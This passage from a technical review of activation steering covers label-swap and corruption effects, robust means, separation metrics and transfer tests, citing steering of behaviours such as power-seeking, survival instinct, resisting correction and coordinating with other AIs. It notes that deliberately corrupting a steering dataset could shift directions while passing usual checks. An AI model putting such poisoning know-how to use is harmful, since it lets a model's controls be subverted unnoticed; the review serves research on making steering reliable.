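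With only 10 pairs, most directions from the instruction prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from the full data. The prompts that only filled in the answer needed about 150 pairs to reach that level, but the instruction prompts didn't steer any better. Every positive example began with one instruction and every negative example with another, so every pair contained the same difference in wording, which made the pairs more consistent. A direction may therefore stabilize with few pairs because it contains a consistent confounder.

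For a given way of building pairs, more examples do help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that larger sets gave better steering even though the raw difference between the classes got smaller. Sampling error accounts for both results. With n independent examples in each class, the expected squared length of the estimated difference is

‖δ‖² + (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n,

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The second term is noise. It makes directions from small sets longer without making them more accurate, and it shrinks as n grows. This also fits another of the paper's findings, that directions from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the text fell apart.

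### Swapped labels shorten the direction

Mislabelling is one of the commonest errors in a dataset, and its effect on the difference of means is easy to calculate. Let d_k be the positive activation minus the negative one in pair k, so that the average of all the d_k is δ. Swapping the labels of a pair turns d_k into −d_k. If someone swaps a randomly chosen fraction ε of the pairs, the remaining fraction 1 − ε still contributes δ on average, and the swapped fraction contributes −δ. The expected result is

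(1 − ε)δ − εδ = (1 − 2ε)δ.

Swapping fewer than half of the labels shortens the direction without rotating it. With 20% of the labels swapped, it keeps 60% of its length, and with 40% swapped, it keeps 20%. At 50% its length is zero, and above 50% it points the opposite way.

In a finite sample the swapped pairs won't average exactly δ, so the direction does turn a little. With n pairs, the error has a typical length of

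2σ√(ε(1 − ε)/n),

where σ² is the mean squared distance of the pair differences from δ. In Braun's thesis, the pair differences for the most steerable behaviours were about twice as long as their average, which makes σ about 1.7 times the length of δ. With 800 pairs, the direction would then turn by about 5 degrees at 20% swapped and 17 degrees at 40%.

Multiplying the steering strength by 1/(1 − 2ε) corrects for the shortened vector when steering by addition. Orthogonalisation needs no correction because it rescales the vector to length 1. But this assumes that the labelling errors are random. If all the swapped labels are in pairs about computer code, and the concept has a different effect in code than in conversation, the vector's direction will change.

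### Corrupted examples in practice

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how corrupted training pairs affect steering directions for six behaviours, including power-seeking and a survival instinct. They computed each direction from 800 pairs and measured its effect on 200 test questions, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with repeats in two 7-billion-parameter models. In each experiment they corrupted up to 40% of the pairs by swapping labels, inserting strings of random characters, or substituting pairs from a different behaviour.

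The same kind of calculation gives a prediction for all three. Random strings have roughly the same average activation in both classes, so they cancel and leave (1 − ε)δ. Pairs for another behaviour add a multiple of that behaviour's direction, δ_B.

| Corruption of a fraction ε of pairs | Expected direction | Length left at ε = 0.2 | Length left at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | (1 − ε)δ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
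| Swapped labels | (1 − 2ε)δ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pairs for another behaviour | (1 − ε)δ + εδ_B | depends on δ_B | depends on δ_B |

Random strings at 40% should therefore do about as much harm as swapped labels at 20%, and the results roughly agree. Random strings had little effect on steering even at 40%. Swapped labels had little effect up to about 20%, but above that they seriously weakened steering for most behaviours. Both types of corruption shortened the direction but hardly changed its angle. Across all types of corruption, Anderson and colleagues estimate that steering mostly tolerates corruption of 10% to 20% of the examples.

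That figure depends on how Anderson and colleagues set the steering strength. They tuned it on the clean direction and then kept it fixed, so a shorter direction meant weaker steering. Most people who use steering tune the strength for each new direction, and would correct much of the shortening without knowing that anything was wrong. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning would make steering almost immune to swapped labels. It would not help with pairs for another behaviour, because these rotate the direction as well as shorten it.

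How far the direction turns depends on how the two behaviours are related. The directions for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67. If they are equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs for one with pairs for the other halves the direction's component along δ and turns the direction by about 24 degrees. For coordination and power-seeking, whose cosine was 0.80, the same replacement leaves 94% of the component and turns the direction by about 11 degrees. In the experiments, corruption with pairs for an opposed behaviour weakened the intended behaviour and shifted the model towards the other one. When the behaviours were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and the intended behaviour sometimes became stronger.

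Part of the shift towards an opposed behaviour is probably a loss of suppression. The clean direction for coordination has a component of −0.67 along the opposed behaviour's direction, so steering with it suppresses that behaviour. At 40% corruption, the calculated component is almost exactly zero, so steering would neither suppress nor promote that behaviour. In a minority of cases in the two larger models, the second behaviour's score did not rise.

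Someone could deliberately corrupt a dataset in this way, and the usual checks might miss it. At moderate levels of corruption, steering still changed the intended behaviour, and scores on a 100-question general-knowledge test barely changed. Testing a new direction on behaviours it isn't supposed to affect would be a better check.

### What a robust mean repairs

Robust mean estimators replace the ordinary average with one that limits the influence of examples that don't fit. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with one that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. Roughly, it uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the further away they are, and returns the weighted average. Anderson's team applied it separately to the positive and negative activations, then subtracted one result from the other.

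On clean data this changed almost nothing. With random strings, it matched the clean direction's performance at up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close to the clean performance except at 40%, mainly by restoring the direction's length rather than its angle. It also removed most of the effect of pairs for an opposed behaviour.

The estimator was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one case, it gave less weight to the clean examples than to the injected ones, and the direction ended up closer to the injected behaviour than it would have been with an ordinary mean. An estimator that uses only distances cannot determine which of two overlapping groups is the right one.

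The other robust estimators mostly gave the same result as the ordinary mean. One of them, which deletes outliers, often found none. Guarantees for such methods typically assume that the clean data are roughly Gaussian and that there are many more examples than dimensions, but an activation can have 4,096 dimensions and these datasets had 800 pairs. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain these results. With 8,068 training examples, the results varied less from run to run, but corruption still did harm and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of the damage.

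Anderson and colleagues also tried subtracting within each pair before taking a robust mean of the differences. This should make swapped labels easier to spot, because a mislabelled activation lies, on average, ‖δ‖ from the centre of its assigned class, while a reversed difference lies 2‖δ‖ from the centre of the correct differences. But it usually removed less of the corruption than treating the classes separately.

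None of these estimators could have fixed the skewed topics in Xenos and colleagues' experiment. Because 90% of the examples came from one topic, a robust mean would treat the other 10% as outliers and make the imbalance worse. Contrastive covariance steering can detect such a skew because it compares the examples with those of other concepts. It has no special protection against wrong labels, which would distort the means and scatter matrices it starts from.

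## Correlational studies: does class separation predict steering success?

Even with sound examples, some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. An obvious way to predict which ones is to measure how well the positive and negative activations separate. In multiple-choice tests, behaviours with better-separated activations do tend to steer better. But separation is a poor guide for choosing between methods, layers or parts of a network, because a direction can separate the classes almost perfectly and still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one.

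### Measuring separation and steerability

As in the earlier examples, d' is the gap between the class means along a direction, divided by the spread within each class. If the two spreads differ, the formula averages the variances:

d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means along the chosen direction, usually δ, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances along it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses the activations themselves:

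SNR = ‖δ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the two classes.

Suppose the positive activations are (3, 2) and (5, −2) and the negative ones are (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The class means are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so δ = (4, 0). Along δ, each class has a variance of 1, which gives d' = 4. The second coordinate adds a variance of 4 to each class, so the SNR is 16/(5 + 5) = 1.6. If the second coordinates were 6 and −6 instead of 2 and −2, d' would still be 4 because it counts only variation along δ, but the SNR, which counts variation in every direction, would fall to about 0.22.

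Steerability measures the result of steering. In a multiple-choice test, a model gives each possible answer a logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. Researchers subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the target answer, average over the test questions, and repeat this at several steering strengths α. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

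steerability = Σ(α_k − ᾱ)(m_k − m̄) / Σ(α_k − ᾱ)²,

where m_k is the average logit difference at strength α_k, and bars mark averages over the strengths. If the logit difference is −1, 0.5 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 4/2 = 2. Each unit of strength then multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4 (e²).

Steering can have a good average effect and still fail on some questions. For example, a slope of 2 might come from half the questions moving by 5 and the other half by −1. Researchers therefore also report the anti-steered share, the fraction of questions on which steering lowers the logit difference.

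### Better-separated behaviours are easier to steer

Braun and colleagues tested each of their 36 behaviours in Llama 2 on 500 questions, using a direction computed from 250 other pairs. The share of anti-steered questions ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst, where steering was as likely to hurt as to help. Behaviours with higher directional agreement (the average cosine similarity between individual pair differences and δ) had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steered questions, as did behaviours with a higher d' along δ. The two classes hardly overlapped along δ for the most steerable behaviours but overlapped heavily for the least steerable.

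These results come from one model and one layer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) covers six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the SNR and steerability for every dataset at each layer. Across all the models, the two correlated at r = 0.76, so the SNR accounted for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models and also held within each of the three groups of datasets.

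Such a correlation could arise just because some layers or datasets are better than others for both separation and steering. To check this, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what was left, then did the same with each dataset's average. The table gives Pearson's r, which measures how well a straight line fits, followed by Spearman's ρ, which uses only the rank order.

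| Measure | Comparing datasets, layer averages removed | Comparing layers, dataset averages removed |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.07 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions can separate the two classes, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. Neither predicts steering success better than the simpler measures. The SNR ranks datasets better than it ranks layers, so it is more useful for deciding whether to steer a behaviour than for choosing a layer.

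Bhattarai and Alhanai call the SNR the best predictor, but this depends on using Pearson's r. By rank, directional agreement did slightly better in all six models. The two measures are closely related anyway. If the members of each pair are no more alike than random examples, directional agreement is approximately

√(SNR / (1 + SNR)),

so an SNR of 1/3 corresponds to an agreement of 0.5. The SNR and directional agreement are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

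The published uncertainty ranges, such as 0.78 to 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, are probably too narrow. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so thousands of layer-and-dataset combinations contain much less information than thousands of separate behaviours would. If only the 38 datasets counted as independent, the 95% range around the correlation of 0.76 would be about 0.58 to 0.87, which is still a strong relationship.

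### Does the ratio measure recovery of the true direction?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high SNR means δ is close to the concept's true direction. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they tested this on synthetic activations. Each activation contained some amount of a target feature plus 20 to 120 background features. The positive examples contained more of the target feature on average, while the background had the same distribution in both classes. Across 6,000 runs of 400 pairs each, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between δ and the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of active background features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped.

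The high correlation is mostly a consequence of the design. Because the background is the same in both classes, sampling noise is the only thing that can turn δ away from the true direction. By the earlier formula for the length of an estimated difference, the cosine is then approximately

√(1 − 1/(n · SNR)),

where n is the number of pairs. Since n was 400 in every run, the SNR almost determines the cosine. At an SNR of 0.005 the cosine is about 0.71, and at 0.05 it is already 0.97.

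Sampling noise can't explain much of the variation between real behaviours. Braun and colleagues found that directions computed from different samples of 200 to 500 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.99, yet steering still worked far better for some behaviours than for others. Where it worked poorly, δ was a precise estimate of the average difference, but that average was not a good steering direction for many of the questions. This explanation fits the low directional agreement better than the idea that δ missed the true direction. If the concept changes activations differently from one question to the next, there may be no single true direction.

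### A study of 50 behaviours that found no link

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the model's free-text answers showed each behaviour. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not correlate significantly with this rating (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak correlation but not a strong one.

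One possible reason is that Bas and Novak did not divide the size of the difference by the spread within each class. The paper describes this size both as a distance between activations and as a gap in rated trait expression, so it is unclear which one they used. For behaviours from the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated steerability with ‖δ‖² alone. In the Qwen and Gemma models, r was between 0.60 and 0.72, which was not far below the correlation for the SNR in most cases and above it in the smaller Qwen model. But in Llama 3.1 8B, which Bas and Novak used, r was −0.03, compared with 0.70 for the SNR.

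That explanation is incomplete. The rank correlation for raw size in the same model was 0.49, whereas Bas and Novak's was −0.12. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled all the layers, while Bas and Novak used only one. At a single layer of Llama 2, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the more steerable behaviours had longer pair differences. Another reason to expect raw size to matter is that steerability measures the effect of adding one full δ. If the later layers responded linearly, doubling the length of δ would double the steerability.

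The measure of success probably matters as well. Steerability is the change in the model's preference, so the initial preference cancels out. Bas and Novak used the average rating under steering, which is also high for traits that the model shows without steering. Their ratings rose with steering strength up to a point, then fell as the text broke down. For most behaviours, ratings trended downwards across strengths of 1 to 20. A longer vector reaches the breaking point at a lower multiplier, so extra length would raise ratings at low strengths and lower them at high ones, and the two effects could cancel. Braun and colleagues used multipliers only between −1.5 and 1.5, where the text is less likely to break down.

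Bas and Novak also tested a much wider range of behaviours. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits but only 51.4 for public figures, while asking the same model to play those figures scored 89.1. Examples of Marie Curie's manner may be very different from ordinary text, but adding the average difference to the model's activations doesn't supply facts about her life. Bas and Novak created each contrast with five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, so part of the separation reflects the wording of those prompts, as with the instruction prompts in Braun's experiments.

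These explanations are hard to tell apart because the studies differ in all of these ways at once. Computing the SNR for the same 50 behaviours would be an easy test of the first explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai relied on multiple-choice questions, which they list as a limitation, so the strong correlation they found may not carry over to free text.

### Why the best-separating method need not steer best

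The studies that found a link all used the difference of means and varied only the behaviour or layer, so they don't show whether the link holds between methods on the same behaviour. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the linear discriminant more than doubled d' by turning away from δ. A behaviour with twice the gap between its class means would also have twice the d', but with no change of direction. A higher d' is therefore a good sign for steering when it comes from a larger gap, but can be a bad sign when it comes from a different direction. A method can also steer well despite poor separation, as LAT did in image models when it removed watermarks it barely detected.

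*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever direction one uses to measure it, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Along the discriminant, even the least steerable behaviours separated completely, and a behaviour's d' there had no significant correlation with its d' along δ. The thesis also measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations it used to fit the discriminant. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and when there are more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can generally separate any two groups, even with random labels.

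### Linear accessibility

Layers can differ in the same way. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa argues that what matters is whether the model's own output layer can decode the concept from the activation.

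The logit lens, a 2020 technique that requires no training, takes an activation from the middle of the network, skips the remaining layers, and converts it into scores for the next token. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score under the logit lens.

To test the measure, Billa built sets of prompts with one-word answers. Each set had two possible answers, with about 22 prompts for each. The steering direction was the difference of means between prompts with the target answer and the rest. Across 24 sets, the highest linear accessibility at any layer predicted the largest rise in the target answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For questions about which continent a country is in, accessibility peaked at about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. For questions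 about odd and even numbers, accessibility was usually below 0.05 and steering changed the probability by less than 0.01.

Some of that correlation comes from concepts that score low on both measures. Without the sets whose accessibility was 0.1 or less, it fell to about 0.5 in the two smaller models that Billa singles out, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others. The correlation also weakened to 0.18, which was not significant, when the prompts differed in format and number of possible answers. Accessibility also doesn't measure how much room there is for improvement. Prompts about gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering added only 0.012 to the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4.

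Accessibility also helped to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was zero for the first 16 layers on all five of Billa's main types of prompt. Steering towards Paris on prompts about London had no effect at layer 13, the usual middle-layer choice, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". For four of the five types, the layer with the highest accessibility was the best or nearly the best for steering. For the fifth, geography, steering at that layer had 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

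Billa's explanation is that the steering vector goes through roughly the same conversion as the activation it is added to. If the output layer converts the vector into a high score for "Paris", adding it makes "Paris" more likely. This works well near the end of the network, where few layers remain. Steering in general can't require it, because behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy respond best at middle layers, where later layers can still turn the vector into words. In Billa's refusal test on a small Llama model, the two classes separated almost perfectly at the middle layer, and steering there worked. Linear accessibility is probably most useful for one-word answers, since it measures whether the model is about to output a particular word.

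### Directions that steer backwards

Each layer's attention step consists of many attention heads, each of which adds to the residual stream. A popular method, inference-time intervention, ranks the heads by how well their outputs separate positive from negative examples. For each of the best heads, it then adds the mean output on positive examples minus the mean output on negative examples to the head's output. The method assumes that if an output is higher when the concept is present, raising it will promote the concept.

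A direction that separates classes well often fails to steer the model as intended. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using five concepts such as corrigibility and truthfulness. For every combination of model and concept, they found heads whose directions detected the concept well but suppressed it when added. One head in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, yet adding more of its direction made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

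Unlike ordinary anti-steering, which affects only some inputs, this reversal holds on average, so subtracting the direction promotes the concept.

Torop and colleagues also compared heads with whole layers in Gemma 3 12B. Braun and colleagues steered whole layers, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Torop and colleagues considered only directions with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and counted those with a steady effect of at least a given size on the model's average score.

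| | Directions tested | Effect of 0.1 or more: backwards / as intended | Effect of 0.3 or more | Effect of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 / 95 | 42 / 52 | 21 / 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 / 13 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 8 |

Nearly half of the heads with a clear effect steered the model opposite to the intended direction, so a high AUC barely helped predict the sign of the effect. Whole layers rarely showed this reversal, and it was weak when they did. The result is compatible with the studies that linked separation to steerability, because those studies used whole layers.

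EleutherAI's worst-case argument suggests why heads might be different. If a linear score of the whole activation detects the concept, adding δ must raise that score, but this isn't guaranteed for a single component. Suppose that when the concept is present, other parts of the network add 3 to the final score and one head's output rises from 0 to 1. Later layers subtract that output from the score, so the total is 2 with the concept and 0 without it. The head's output detects the concept perfectly, yet raising it lowers the score. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism in real models, so this is only one possible explanation.

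Torop and colleagues found a way to detect backwards heads without generating any text. When they steered a backwards head, later heads that detect the concept tended to respond as if it were absent. The average response of those later heads indicated the correct sign for 82% of 90 selected directions. Torop and colleagues then used this measure to decide which heads to reverse in inference-time intervention, which improved the results in 27 of 30 tests on free text, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

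### Predicting success from the first few words

Measuring how the network responds to steering can also help with whole layers. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each answer as missing the concept, successful, or spoiled by steering, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and method, partly because the strengths tested included some that were far too low or too high.

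Their predictor, SteerBoost, lets the steered model write its first few tokens, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these differences at several layers, along with the vector's length and the steering strength, to predict which of the three groups the full answer will fall into.

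For difference-of-means directions, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the three groups) of about 0.80 on concepts it had trained on and 0.72 on new ones. It recognised spoiled answers most easily, identifying 87% to 93% of them correctly. It most often confused successful answers with those where the concept was missing. More than three-quarters of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

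The direction of the change in later layers was more informative than its size. The most informative sign was whether the steered activation, and the shift that steering caused, still pointed along the steering vector. This may help explain why raw size was a poor predictor of steering success in Bas and Novak's study, since a large change can point in an unhelpful direction.

SteerBoost is more practical than the SNR because it predicts whether a particular prompt will work at a particular strength, rather than giving one number for a whole behaviour. But much of its accuracy may come from detecting strengths that are too low or too high, so its score of 0.72 on new concepts doesn't mean it can explain why one concept is easier to steer than another. It is still useful for choosing a strength. Trying strengths in the order SteerBoost recommended found a working one about 98% as often as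 trying them all, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

Fan and colleagues also compared the difference of means with the weights of a classifier trained to separate the classes. The classifier's directions succeeded less often in Qwen (11% against 19%) but slightly more often in Gemma (23% against 22%) and Llama (18% against 16%). Each method had its own range of steering strengths, so small gaps mean little. Even so, whether the classifier's directions were worse for steering depended on the model.

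### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that some third factor could produce both good separation and good steering. A plausible one is how well the model understands the behaviour. If it can't tell which answer is the risk-averse one, the activations for the two answers will overlap, leaving little difference for a steering vector to capture. Making the examples easier to separate wouldn't improve the model's understanding.

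The multiple-choice format could also contribute to the correlation. Researchers took activations at the answer token and measured steering success by the model's preference between the same two kinds of answer. A behaviour that the model distinguishes clearly in this format would score well on both separation and steering success, whether or not the direction changes the model's behaviour in conversation.

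A better test of cause is to change the separation and see whether steering changes with it. For example, swapping the labels in 20% of the pairs shortens δ to 60% of its length, which cuts the SNR by at least 64%, but a higher steering strength makes up for the shorter δ. Separation can therefore fall sharply without making the direction any worse.

The SNR can also rise while the direction gets worse, so choosing the dataset with the higher SNR can mean choosing the worse direction. In the earlier example of a topic whose vector is three times as long as the concept's, going from a 50/50 split to 70/30 raises ‖δ‖² from 1 to 2.44 (in units of the concept's squared length) and slightly lowers the topic's variance within each class. The SNR therefore more than doubles, but the cosine similarity between δ and the concept's direction falls from 1 to 0.64.

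## Transfer tests: new prompts, answer formats and settings

Most of the experiments so far tested a direction on questions from the dataset used to find it. Real users word their prompts differently, developers add their own standing instructions, and few people ask for an answer of A or B. Later work on this problem builds on *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that directions usually kept working when the prompt changed, with some clear failures, and that steering often didn't work as intended even when the prompt stayed the same.

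### Prompt changes across 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. Their 40 datasets covered personality, political and religious views, truthfulness, sycophancy and risky behaviours such as power-seeking. Each question offered two answers, A and B. For each dataset, they computed a direction from 40% of the questions, used another 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the rest.

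Each distribution shift used an added sentence that told the model to have or to lack the behaviour. For example, one dataset tests whether the model thinks humans are watching it, and the added sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the opposite. The sentence either came before the user's question or replaced the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In two of the four shifts, the direction came from ordinary prompts, and the test question followed a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the direction came from prompts with one kind of system prompt, and the test question followed a sentence of the opposite kind. All the vectors had the same length, so differences in length can't explain the results.

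Steerability before and after the shift had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so behaviours that were easy to steer on familiar prompts tended to be easy to steer on new ones. Steerability still fell on average, especially in Qwen, where some behaviours also moved far from their original rank. The correlation doesn't measure how much steerability fell, and would be 1 even if the shift halved it for every behaviour.

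Steerability can fall on new prompts either because the old direction is wrong for them or because they are hard to steer with any direction. Tan and colleagues separated these causes with relative steerability, which is the steerability of the old direction on the new prompts divided by that of a direction computed from the new prompts. If the old direction scores 1.2 and the new one 1.6, relative steerability is 0.75.

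Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, though the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the gap in behaviour was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The gap correlated more strongly with the similarity of the two directions (−0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). Tan and colleagues point out that the link between steerability and similar unsteered behaviour is awkward, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

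The study concluded that, overall, directions generalise "reasonably well". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites the same study for the more negative claim that generalisation is often poor.

### Answer letters and anti-steering

Even without any distribution shift, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions in several datasets. In some of these datasets, the questions formed two distinct clusters, one where steering worked as intended and one where it had the opposite effect.

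How well steering worked on a question depended partly on the answer letter. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B matched the behaviour, so neither letter had an advantage in the examples, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B in a dataset on accepting a change to a neutral goal and A in one on self-awareness. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". The letter and whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" together explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

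Such a bias can make steering reduce the behaviour it is meant to increase. Suppose each unit of steering raises the preference for the behaviour by m and the preference for A over B by ℓ. Steerability is then m + ℓ when A matches the behaviour and m − ℓ when B does. If m = 1, ℓ = 2 and A matches the behaviour in half the questions, steerability is 3 for those questions and −1 for the rest.

Balancing the letters doesn't always prevent this. A balanced letter cancels out of the difference of means when the effects of the letter and the behaviour add, as in the earlier formula. But if the behaviour changes the activation differently for A answers and B answers, the difference can still partly depend on the letter.

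Steering on A/B questions also depends on how later layers use the added vector. If they only computed a linear score for A minus B, adding a vector would change that score by the same amount on every question. A vector that raised the score would therefore promote the behaviour when A matched it and suppress the behaviour when B did. Steering can promote the behaviour consistently only if later layers combine the vector with information about which answer each letter stands for. Adding the vector closer to the output leaves fewer layers to do this.

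### Later tests with prompts, datasets and languages

Braun and colleagues confirmed, using seven kinds of training prompt, that steering is unreliable on single questions. *Where to Steer* (2026) reused Tan and colleagues' prompt shifts and found that steering generally worked better after an encouraging sentence in the user's prompt than after a discouraging one. It also found cases where steering at a fixed layer reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase.

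Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77 without a shift and 0.59 with one), and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset supplied both the examples used to find the direction and the test questions, so either could explain why some behaviours were more steerable than others.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested transfer across cues and datasets, using directions meant to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that could influence their answer. The size of the effect depended mainly on the cue and dataset in the test. It was correlated with how well the test setting's own direction worked there, but not with how well the transferred direction had worked in its original setting. In Qwen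 3.5 9B, steering was consistently effective only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but directions from every dataset worked on it. Some directions that had no effect in their own setting therefore worked in another.

This makes simple measures of transfer hard to interpret. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) computes a direction's average effect on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and divides it by the effect on the same prompts in English. A score of 0.6 could mean that the direction is partly wrong for the other languages, or that the model is harder to steer in those languages whatever direction is used. Relative steerability would distinguish the two, but it requires computing a new direction in each language.

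Some directions depend on superficial features of the input. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimised a single vector on 48,000 examples of a numerical task. The vector worked on new examples of the same kind but failed when the same integers were written as English words. This result may not apply to ordinary behaviour directions, because the vector had to make the model compute something new, which is harder than changing its tone or opinions.

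### Testing more models

Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of these methods uses a fixed direction for a behaviour such as sycophancy, so the results are only indirect evidence about the directions that Tan and colleagues studied.

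The first method, DoLa, uses the logit lens to read next-token probabilities from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises most by the final layer, without adding a vector. Its inventors had tested it on the first Llama family. It raised the accuracy of that family's 7-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models that Da Silva and colleagues tried, only Pythia also improved on this measure, from 23% to 26%, and the largest Qwen 2 dropped from 44% to 39%. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with earlier ones didn't help distinguish them.

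The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt contains "hot → cold" and "big → small", a language model will usually complete "tall →" with "short". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten such examples. Researchers add it to the activation for a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation for the new prompt. Even in normal use, then, both methods take a vector from one prompt format and apply it to another.

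The researchers computed new vectors for each model, so they tested whether the method works across models, not whether one vector transfers between them. They used 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy the model reaches with five examples in the prompt.

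| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Tuning helped function vectors a lot, which suggests that some apparent failures on new models came from not adjusting the settings. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no useful effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The original method assumes that a few heads are enough. Even with tuning, about a quarter of combinations didn't recover half the accuracy.

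The variation between models doesn't necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that the same behaviours are steerable in different models, since they ranked behaviours within each model and used a different method. The rankings were still similar when they extended the comparison to a small Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Function vectors can also encode the format of the examples they are computed from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) computed antonym vectors from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions, and added them to English prompts. The vectors from French examples could make the model give the antonym in French, and those from multiple-choice questions could make it use multiple-choice formatting. The paper also proposes concept vectors, which are computed only from attention heads that respond similarly in every format. Their effects were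 more stable across formats, but smaller.

### Reassigning the answer letters

When steering makes a model choose answer C more often, it may have changed the model's judgement or only made the letter C more likely. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations by keeping the steering direction fixed and changing what the letters stood for.

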